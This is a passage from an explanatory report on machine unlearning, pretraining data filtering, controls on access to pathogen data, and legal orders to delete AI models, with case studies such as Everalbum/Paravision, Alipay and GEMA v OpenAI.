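Even TOFU stops being useful when researchers leave out the comparison with the retrained model, as Yoon and colleagues say several later papers have done. The score then depends on how rarely the model gives the true answer, so a model that refuses every question scores best. A properly retrained model would score worse because it would sometimes guess correctly or know the answer from other sources.

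#### Testing what further training brings back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether a model still holds knowledge after unlearning. They applied an unlearning method to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of various historical events. Then they trained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event gives no clue to the year of another, so if the model did much better than guessing on the held-back facts, its weights must have kept them.

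The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, representation misdirection, and training on wrong answers. Each test used 628 facts for the further training and held back 157. The researchers considered only cases in which unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, because damaging the whole model would also make it forget.

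They measured success with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-back facts, after further training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on them, after the same training}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple-choice and some of the right answers were lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Guessing yields 25%, so the unlearned model would still have kept about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

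Deeb and Roger strengthened representation misdirection on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on other material had fallen to 25%, and further training still brought back most of the dates. This suggests that the methods weren't failing because they had to preserve the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger also recovered the removed knowledge from a model whose developers had specifically tried to make it resist further training.

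Unlearning worked better in one test, in which Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays of invented people in a short extra round of training and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing, with two of the three methods, but stayed high with representation misdirection. They suspect that a short extra round changes a model only superficially and is easier to undo. If so, a company might be able to remove a customer's records that it added at the end of training, but text scraped from the web for the main training run would stay. They caution that they tried only one set of facts of this kind.

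The test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it has gone, since a better attempt might still recover it. The test also covers only facts. To test a skill such as programming in the same way, researchers would have to divide it into parts that don't help with each other, and Deeb and Roger doubt this is feasible. Face matching would present the same difficulty.

Yoon and colleagues also cite studies in which "forgotten" material came back when researchers rephrased a question, asked it in another language, or even just stored the model's weights with fewer digits to save space. They describe experiments by Martin Pawelczyk and others, who trained models partly on sabotaged examples and then tried to make the models unlearn them. Unlearning often failed to remove the bad behaviour. These experiments are more relevant to capabilities than tests of factual recall are, because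 the researchers knew which data had caused the behaviour and could check whether it stopped.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are mostly more selective. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into more interpretable features, then turned down the features connected with dangerous biology.

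The method of Li and colleagues disturbs all of a layer's activations alike. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) refines it by disturbing only selected features. Lizzo and Heck report good results from leaving the main model unchanged and correcting its answers with two small models, one trained with the data to be forgotten and one without it.

These methods do less damage to the rest of the model. But the first two measure forgetting with WMDP, which has no model retrained without the data for comparison, and the third doesn't change the main model's weights, so all three are better described as improvements in suppression than as removal. Of the recent results described here, only the replay method shows removal in the strict sense, and it works only if someone recorded the training run for that purpose.

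A product built around a language model can also keep banned data outside the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 and includes systems that search documents, remember earlier conversations and use other software. Such a system may hold the same personal detail in its weights, a search index and its stored memories. If the developer removes the detail only from the weights, the system can still retrieve it from the index or stored memories. The survey concludes that testing the model alone does not establish removal from the whole system or after later updates.

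### When suppression might satisfy the law

Suppression may be enough where the law concerns what people can find out. Bogen and colleagues compare it with a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a request that Google remove links from its search results. Google had to remove the links from the EU versions of its search engine and take measures that would at least "seriously discourage" people there from reaching them, but it did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. A language model that reliably withholds someone's address would give that person much the same protection.

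Restricting a model's outputs is a poor remedy when the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, because the data would remain in the training set and continue to influence the model. Bogen and colleagues think retraining without the data could be enough in this case, even if the new model can still infer something about the person from data that other people agreed to share. For material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child abuse, they think removal may be necessary, but that the developer would still have to control what the model can produce.

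Under the GDPR, much depends on who can access the weights, because the EDPB's test of anonymity is based on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders can usually only query it, so strong suppression might keep that likelihood low. With an open-weight model, anyone can further train it as Deeb and Roger did, and their results make it hard to argue that suppression alone has made such a model anonymous. Filters around the model don't help either, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

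Suppressing information can also require a company to keep it, because a filter can block a person's phone number only if it can recognise the number.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask for reasonable best efforts and look at the steps a developer took, since perfect results aren't achievable. This standard resembles the wording of the Canadian order against Clearview and has the same weakness. The developer has to decide which records count as a person's data (for example, whether a family photo belongs to everyone in it) and how hard to look for them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it did enough.

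### Has any company used unlearning to obey a regulator?

Bogen and colleagues, who include law professors and researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discuss deletion duties at length without naming a company that has satisfied a regulator by unlearning. Yoon and colleagues don't name one either. This is weak evidence that no company has done so, because a company need not publish how it dealt with an order.

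The cases so far have given companies little reason to try removing the effect of banned data from their models. The British and Canadian orders against Clearview did not require changes to its matching model. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, €15 million in 2024, but according to Xu and colleagues, the company got the decision set aside in court.

A company ordered to make a model unlearn data could propose cheaper measures, such as filtering the model's answers immediately and leaving the data out of the next model it trains. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could collect many people's deletion requests and handle them together in one retraining run. For a company that replaces its models regularly, the main extra cost would be finding the records. However, the old model would keep whatever it had learned for as long as it stayed in use.

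## Do limits on data work better before training than after?

Leaving data out before training works better than removing its effect afterwards. In experiments that compared the two, restoring knowledge that had been left out took at least 1.5 times as much further training as restoring knowledge that had been removed by unlearning, and in the best cases more than ten times as much. But anyone who has the model's weights and the missing data can still put the knowledge back, often for less than $100. How well a data ban works therefore depends on when it takes effect and on whether the data stays out of reach once the model is released.

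Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before training starts. Unlearning is meant to approximate the model that filtering produces directly, so experiments on filtered models also indicate how much perfect unlearning could achieve.

### Training a model without one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They wanted the models to lack background knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this with questions from WMDP, Li and colleagues' test, which covers related but harmless science.

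The filter had three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, decided which of the rest to keep.

The strict version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% there. Both versions removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) put the classifier's precision at 44%, meaning more than half of the documents it flagged did not belong to the subject.

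Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, but a developer whose model already exists would have to repeat the whole training run with filtered data.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the unwanted subject, they scored at chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. On multiple-choice questions about that subject, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models that O'Brien and colleagues had treated with circuit breaking after training. This method, like representation misdirection, scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject.

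Acting after training worked about as well as filtering until O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on text about the subject. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. A business that adapts a model with circuit breaking to its own documents could restore the unwanted knowledge by accident.

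### The price of putting the knowledge back

Those 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, because WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the protection comes from the scarcity of the data.

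Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the data is not scarce. Protein language models learn from the sequences of proteins much as a chatbot's model learns from text. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without data on viruses. These models did worse on tasks involving viruses than models trained with that data, but about as well on most other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. But most viral protein data is already public, and further training on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model.

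### Filtering single words

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a few words on an otherwise unrelated page can contain useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore built a classifier that marks individual tokens. In one version of their method, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder in the input.

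As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject they chose medicine, and they tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They measured the result as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out whole documents slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 30, and hiding single tokens slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. A model trained on unfiltered data could therefore have learned as much medicine as the token-filtered model with less than one 7,000th of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams but lost only a little knowledge of biology.

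The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than those tested. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Even in the smaller models they tested, a slight rise in the classification error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more of its other knowledge.

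Timing also matters within a training run. *DETER* (2026), summarizing Rathi and Radford's results, reports that the suppression was weaker when they started masking tokens later in training.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues propose a different way to deal with text that a classifier misses. The developer reserves a small share of the model's weights for the restricted subject and treats the training text in three ways:

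- Text labelled as restricted adjusts only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off.
- Unlabelled text can adjust all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. These weights specialise in the restricted subject during training, so unlabelled text about it mostly changes them and has little effect on the other weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. The remaining weights learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

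They also trained a small model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took as much further training as it did with a strictly filtered model. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, each with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. From a single training run, a developer could offer a vaccine laboratory the version with virology and everyone else the version without it.

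When half of the training text had no labels, removing the modules worked better than filtering. The model without its modules predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while a filtered model did as well as one that had completed 85%. Roland and colleagues suspect that the first figure is as high as 60% because a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning the language in general. In larger models, the gap on restricted subjects was wider.

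These methods fit poorly with a data-collection ban, because they require the developer to gather the restricted data and train on it. They would suit a use restriction better. They also fall short of the strict standard for unlearning. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, training on restricted text updated the shared weights about half the time, so removing a module doesn't remove everything the model learned from that text. A company that expected a deletion order could still put legally doubtful data in a separate module, if the court would accept approximate removal.

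Three of these experiments compared how much further training it took to restore the missing knowledge with how much it took to undo a treatment applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking as the treatment, and the others used representation misdirection.

| Experiment | Subject | Measure before or during training | Further training needed, relative to the later treatment |
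|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Filtering documents | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Filtering documents | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Not learning to predict marked tokens | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Hiding marked tokens | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Filtering documents strictly | 7 times |
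| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Reserved weights | 7 times |

The results for document filtering range from 1.5 to more than 10 times. The choice of subject may explain part of this range, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Medical facts appear on many kinds of web pages, so a filter that judges whole documents will miss many of them, whereas knowledge related to weapons is probably found in fewer, more specialised texts.

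### What filtering cannot keep out

As with unlearning, a user can get around filtering by supplying the missing material in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that answered each one. The filtered models did well, and presumably would also do well with a search tool that found the same abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this workaround, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the text. They note that a model adds little in such cases, since a person with the search tool could read the abstract. That is less reassuring if the model can reason about the text better than the person can.

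Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic language out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

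Some dangerous skills are so close to useful ones that no filter can separate them cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives hacking as an example, because people who defend computer systems need to know how attackers break in. It also leaves open whether a model could develop a dangerous skill from harmless data. If so, banning obviously dangerous documents would not be enough to prevent it.

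### Restricting data at the source

If people can restore missing knowledge only when they have the data, it makes sense to control who gets it. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls for biology in 2025, at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worked out the idea in detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

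They sort data about pathogens into five levels according to how much it could help an AI system acquire dangerous capabilities. The lowest level, which includes the vast majority of biological data, would remain open to everybody. At the next levels, data providers would log downloads and check users' identities. For the most sensitive data, researchers would need approval in advance and would not receive a copy. They would send their program to a secure computing facility, which would release only checked results and could withhold the weights of any model trained there.

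Their main argument is that code and computing power are widely available, while new data on pathogens takes money and expertise to produce. Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiment gives this some support, because their models did not readily become good at one group of viral proteins by learning from others. Control also has to come early, because high-risk data "can't be recalled" once it is on the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

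Critics worry about delays in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposal would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when scientists everywhere needed data on the new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but perhaps not in the days before.

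Whoever controls the data could also abuse that power. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticises GISAID, a private organisation that runs a major database of virus sequences, for cutting off leading research projects without explanation. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge similar problems at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. They propose an independent board, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. These safeguards seem sensible, but they would need money and a new law.

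The framework could also set its limits in the wrong place. It assumes that models need certain kinds of data to learn dangerous skills, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that it would need revision if models could learn the same skills from data at a lower level. Harmless records can also become risky when combined, according to a memo from EBRC (2026), an American engineering-biology consortium. EBRC wants the US government to manage access to the biological data the government holds. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, researchers could get the data there.

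NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes controlling who may use the AI systems, with stricter checks for riskier tools. This can cover existing systems whose weights are not public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that access to the models or the data may also need to be controlled.

### What a ban passed today would change

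Bloomfield and colleagues apply their framework only to newly created data, which is realistic because so much data is already public. A ban on training with certain data would likewise not affect existing models. A developer's next model, trained without the data, would contain less knowledge of the subject it covers, and ordinary adaptation by customers would not restore that knowledge. The ban would therefore take effect gradually, as companies replaced their models.

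How much a ban weakens the next model depends on the kind of data. A ban would work well on results from a specialised laboratory, because few people hold them and no earlier model has learned from them. It would do little to limit face matching, because the method of Deng and colleagues works with any large collection of labelled faces. A developer who lost access to scraped photos could train a similar model on licensed ones.

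Timing matters most for the reference database. A scraping ban that takes effect before anyone has collected a person's photograph can keep that person from being found, even if the matching model was trained years earlier.

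## Can a regulator have the model itself destroyed, and check that it is gone?

Regulators in the United States and South Korea have ordered companies to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. These orders, called model deletion orders or algorithmic disgorgement, remove a capability only if the company cannot replace the model. In the best-documented case, the company behind the photo app Everalbum had a replacement eight months before the order became final. Investigators can often find out whether a company still sells a forbidden model, but they cannot prove that no copy exists.

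### The American orders

The FTC created the remedy in 2019 for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used a personality quiz to gather data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The order, quoted in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, required the firm to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part". The firm had gone bankrupt the year before, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent. Until then the FTC had let offenders keep the models they had built. JOLT Digest gives the examples of Google, which paid $170 million over children's data, and Facebook, which paid $5 billion.

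| Date | Company | The FTC's complaint | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceived Facebook users about the data it gathered | The data and anything derived from them |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Photos from closed accounts, face embeddings, models |
| 2022 | WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its app Kurbo | Collected children's data without proper notice to parents | The data and algorithms built on them |
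| 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as suspects | Images and algorithms built on them |
| 2024 | Outlogic | Sold sensitive location data | Location data, models and derived data, with exceptions |
| January 2025 | Gravy Analytics and other data brokers | Sold sensitive location data | Past location data and products built on them |
| March 2026 | OkCupid | Gave users' photos to a face-recognition company | Nothing |

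The Rite Aid order differs from the others because the FTC objected mainly to how the pharmacy chain used its system. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the case was the first in which the FTC used its power over unfair practices against allegedly discriminatory AI. The FTC also barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. Without that ban, the company could have deleted everything and then bought a similar system.

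The orders against data brokers extend the remedy to products most people wouldn't call AI. Hunton's *FTC finalizes orders against data brokers over sensitive location data* quotes the 2025 wording, "any data products developed using this data", which could cover a mailing list as well as a trained model. Covington's *FTC announces proposed consent orders related to location data* (2024) describes exceptions that let Outlogic keep location data if people consented or if the company made the data anonymous or harmless.

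Since then the FTC has moved away from deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The FTC published its settlement with the dating site OkCupid the same day.

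In 2014, the founder of Clarifai, an AI company, asked OkCupid for data. OkCupid handed over 3 million user photos, and Clarifai trained face-recognition models on them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) records the charge that this broke OkCupid's promises to its users. The settlement bars OkCupid and its sister company from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but it doesn't require any payment or deletion.

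Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, certified in April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them. Clarifai had received the photos twelve years earlier, and a face-recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value by 2026.

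The FTC may also undo older orders. It has set aside its order over Rytr's AI tool for writing reviews, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order* notes that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order did not require deletion. If a company has already destroyed its model, a review could lift its remaining reporting duties but would not bring the model back.

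### Everalbum, which became Paravision

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app launched in 2015. According to the FTC, the company told users in 2018 that face recognition would stay off unless they opted in. But it was on by default until April 2019 for everyone outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU (Biometric Update, *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*). Between September 2017 and August 2019, according to JD Supra, the company also combined images of users' faces with public datasets to train its own face recognition technology. It sold that technology to other businesses under the name Paravision.

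The order became final on 7 May 2021. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had to delete three kinds of material:

- photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days
- face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them, within 90 days
- any "affected work product", within 90 days

The last item, the model deletion order, covers models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using the faces of Ever's users, so one user's photo among millions of lawful ones would be enough to require a model's deletion. The company could keep material only if another legal duty required it, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, and then had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

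Everalbum, which also operated as Paravision, had already replaced the models it was ordered to destroy. It closed its Ever app in 2020 and that September released a new model that used no data from the app's users. In January 2021, it said the order reflected changes it had already made. By the deadline for destroying the old models, 5 August 2021, customers had been able to buy the new one for almost a year. The company therefore lost less than Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, suggested when he wrote that it had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

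Companies normally file their compliance reports with the FTC privately. The FTC agreed to publish Paravision's because the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, requested it during the public consultation, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Paravision's chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022. In it, the company said it was still developing face recognition and selling it to businesses and governments, and described its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world in official tests. It was open to selling to police, military and intelligence customers, subject to conditions.

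Paravision listed three sources of training images: public datasets, employees who had agreed in writing, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent. Public datasets give the weakest assurance, since a dataset can be public without the consent of the people in it. The third source depends on suppliers that an American regulator would find hard to inspect.

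The report covers the deletion in one sentence, in which Paravision confirms that it sent the required sworn statements on time. Paravision did not publish how many models it destroyed, mention any copies that customers might have had on their own computers, or explain whether the old model had helped to build the new one. A company can use an existing model to sort and label new photos, or to train a successor by distillation. Paravision swore that it had not trained its current technology on information collected through Ever, but that would still be true if the old model had only labelled photos collected elsewhere.

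There is no evidence that Paravision did this, but the order's wording leaves it unclear whether it could have. The company could argue that a successor model trained on strangers' faces was not developed "using" the users' faces. The Cambridge Analytica order would cover such a model more easily, because it applies to whatever "originated" even partly from the data.

The order forced Paravision to stop building on users' photos, buy or collect other images, and train again. If the company's sworn statements are true, its products no longer rely on photos of the people in the Ever albums. But the order came too late to take face recognition away from a company that had built it deceptively.

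### Alipay's scoring model

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered the destruction of a narrower kind of model. Alipay, a payment company, had used the records of Kakao Pay, a Korean mobile wallet, to calculate a score for Apple that predicted whether App Store customers would have enough money to cover their purchases.

According to the commission's own account, PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay supplied the data in two stages. Between April and July 2018, it sent information on about 16 million users, in three batches, so that Alipay could build the model. The data included account balances and the number of top-ups, payments and transfers over the previous seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024, it sent data every day so that Alipay could calculate scores and update the model. These daily transfers eventually covered about 40 million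 people, including Android users, who did not need an App Store score.

The commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the model to address "the root cause" of the violations. In the IAPP opinion piece *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min contrasts this with European authorities, which have mostly acted against the underlying data. The EDPB accepts that these authorities could order a model erased if that were proportionate.

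The order fits this model better than it would fit most. Alipay built the model from the unlawful data and fed it that data for five years. The model also served only one purpose, so destroying it would deprive nobody of an unrelated service. Once the daily transfers had stopped, Alipay could no longer calculate new scores for Kakao Pay's users. Destroying the model also prevents Alipay from using what it learned from those users to score another company's customers.

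It is not publicly known whether Alipay has complied. In December 2025 the commission reviewed 108 corrective measures that had been due in the first half of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports that in 103 cases the recipients had carried out the measures or submitted a plan to do so. That figure would count a plan to destroy a model the same as its destruction, and the article does not mention Alipay's model.

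In June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own punishment, finding that users who had agreed to identity checks and billing had not agreed to the scoring, as Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*. Kakao Pay appealed within two weeks. According to 손 (2026), in *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소* ("Kakao Pay: providing data to Alipay was outsourcing"), the company argues that Alipay was only a contractor working on its behalf, so the transfer needed no separate consent. If a higher court agreed, the legal ground for destroying Alipay's model would also weaken. The ruling would come too late for Alipay if it had already destroyed the model, so regulators have reason to be fairly sure of their case before they order something irreversible.

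### Does a model contain copies?

Copyright law offers a separate way to seek a model's destruction. Courts in many countries can order the destruction of unlawful copies, so it matters whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave different answers.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found two acts of copying, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it gave them to a user. German law has an exception that allows people to copy works for automated analysis. The court found that this exception covers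 assembling a training set, but not training that leaves the lyrics themselves in the model. According to the law firm CMS, the exception is for extracting abstract information from a work.

The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025), on the evidence that simple prompts could bring them out. OpenAI had argued that a model stores no texts, only numbers that make certain words more probable, but the court held that it did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail.

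The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its complaint about the training, which took place abroad, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures that Stability had brought into Britain. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the High Court rejected this argument because the weights hold learned patterns and features and do not contain the pictures.

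The two judgments conflict less than The Decoder's headline suggests, because the facts differed. A rough sum shows why an image model cannot contain most of its training pictures. Stable Diffusion's early versions had about a billion weights, four bytes each, and Stability trained them on around two billion images:

4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,000,000,000 images = 2 bytes per image

Two bytes are too few to store a photograph, but that figure is an average, and a model can memorise a few items that appear thousands of times in its training data. A famous chorus appears on far more websites than most photographs in Getty's catalogue. The Munich judges were considering nine specific songs and could see the model reproduce them. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs almost exactly, the London judge would have faced a harder question.

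Courts disagree about what counts as a copy. The Munich court treats a work as being in the model if someone can extract it, while the London court requires the model to have stored the work at some point. American law has not settled the question. Taylor Wessing notes that the judge in Kadrey v. Meta, a case brought by authors, did not consider whether weights are copies and treated memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for books.

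Neither judgment is final. The London judge gave Getty permission to take its argument to the Court of Appeal, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German dispute as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

Even if the German ruling stands, it does not require OpenAI to destroy a model. The court ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining future versions. Filtering alone would fit the judgment badly, because if the memorised lyrics are themselves a copy, a filter leaves that copy in the model. OpenAI could instead move the weights to servers outside Germany and filter what German users see, which would leave the model intact. GEMA also has a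 direct interest in licence fees, which it could not collect on a destroyed model.

#### The Anthropic books settlement

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, but not any model. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times (November 2026).

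The difference follows from an earlier ruling in the case. In June 2025 the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, a defence in American copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The authors' strongest claim therefore concerned the files. Deleting them doesn't change the trained models, but it prevents Anthropic from using the same files to train the next one.

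An American court could order a model destroyed for copyright infringement. The Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, and The New York Times asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed on this ground when it sued in 2023. A judge would first have to find that the training or the model infringed copyright, and could then decide whether to order destruction.

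### Is it fair to destroy the whole model?

There are two arguments for model deletion. The first is that wrongdoers should not keep what they gain. Mintz quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, as arguing that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from the algorithms they develop with it. The second is deterrence. Marketplace's *What does it mean to destroy an algorithm* cites her hope that companies tempted to train on illicit data would decide it was "not worth it".

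Deterrence matters more at the FTC than at an agency with full power to fine. Reuters notes that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged in the OkCupid case. If the FTC cannot fine a company for a first deception and lets it keep the model, the company may well gain more than it loses.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts both benefits but sees a serious flaw in the remedy, which applies to any model trained on tainted data, however little the data contributed. The Everalbum order, for example, covered models developed "in whole or in part" with such data. Under the same wording, a company would have to destroy a large language model worth billions if its training text included one unlawfully copied diary. That loss would bear no relation to the company's gain from the diary or the harm to the diary's owner. Businesses and patients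 who relied on the model would lose it too. The threat of such a loss could also push a blameless developer into settling a weak claim.

Wilf-Townsend would keep model destruction as a remedy but require judges to apply the traditional tests for such orders. They would weigh how culpable the company was, the hardship on each side and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Narrower remedies could include machine unlearning, though it is unreliable, or leaving the data out of the next model.

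These tests would separate the cases sensibly. Everalbum had misled its customers, and destruction caused it little hardship because it had already moved on. Alipay's model consisted almost entirely of the unlawful data. A general-purpose model with a small share of unlawful training data would usually escape destruction, but its developer would have to pay or retrain it.

Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Jotwell reviews together with Wilf-Townsend's article, argues that a deletion order can burden firms that did nothing wrong and miss the one that did, because one company often trains a model that others adapt and sell. Lee also distinguishes deleting a model because of unlawful data from deleting it because of harmful use, as in Rite Aid's case. She compares the Rite Aid deletion to a product recall.

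#### When deletion deters

The deterrent is easy to overstate, because it depends on what the company really loses. Suppose that using forbidden data earns a company an extra profit G, and that a regulator catches such companies with probability p. If the regulator can impose a fine F and a deletion that costs the company L, cheating does not pay when

$$p\,(F+L) > G$$

L is at most the value the model still has when the order arrives or the cost of replacing it, including sales lost in the meantime, whichever is smaller. This is because a sensible company would choose the cheaper of going without the model and replacing it.

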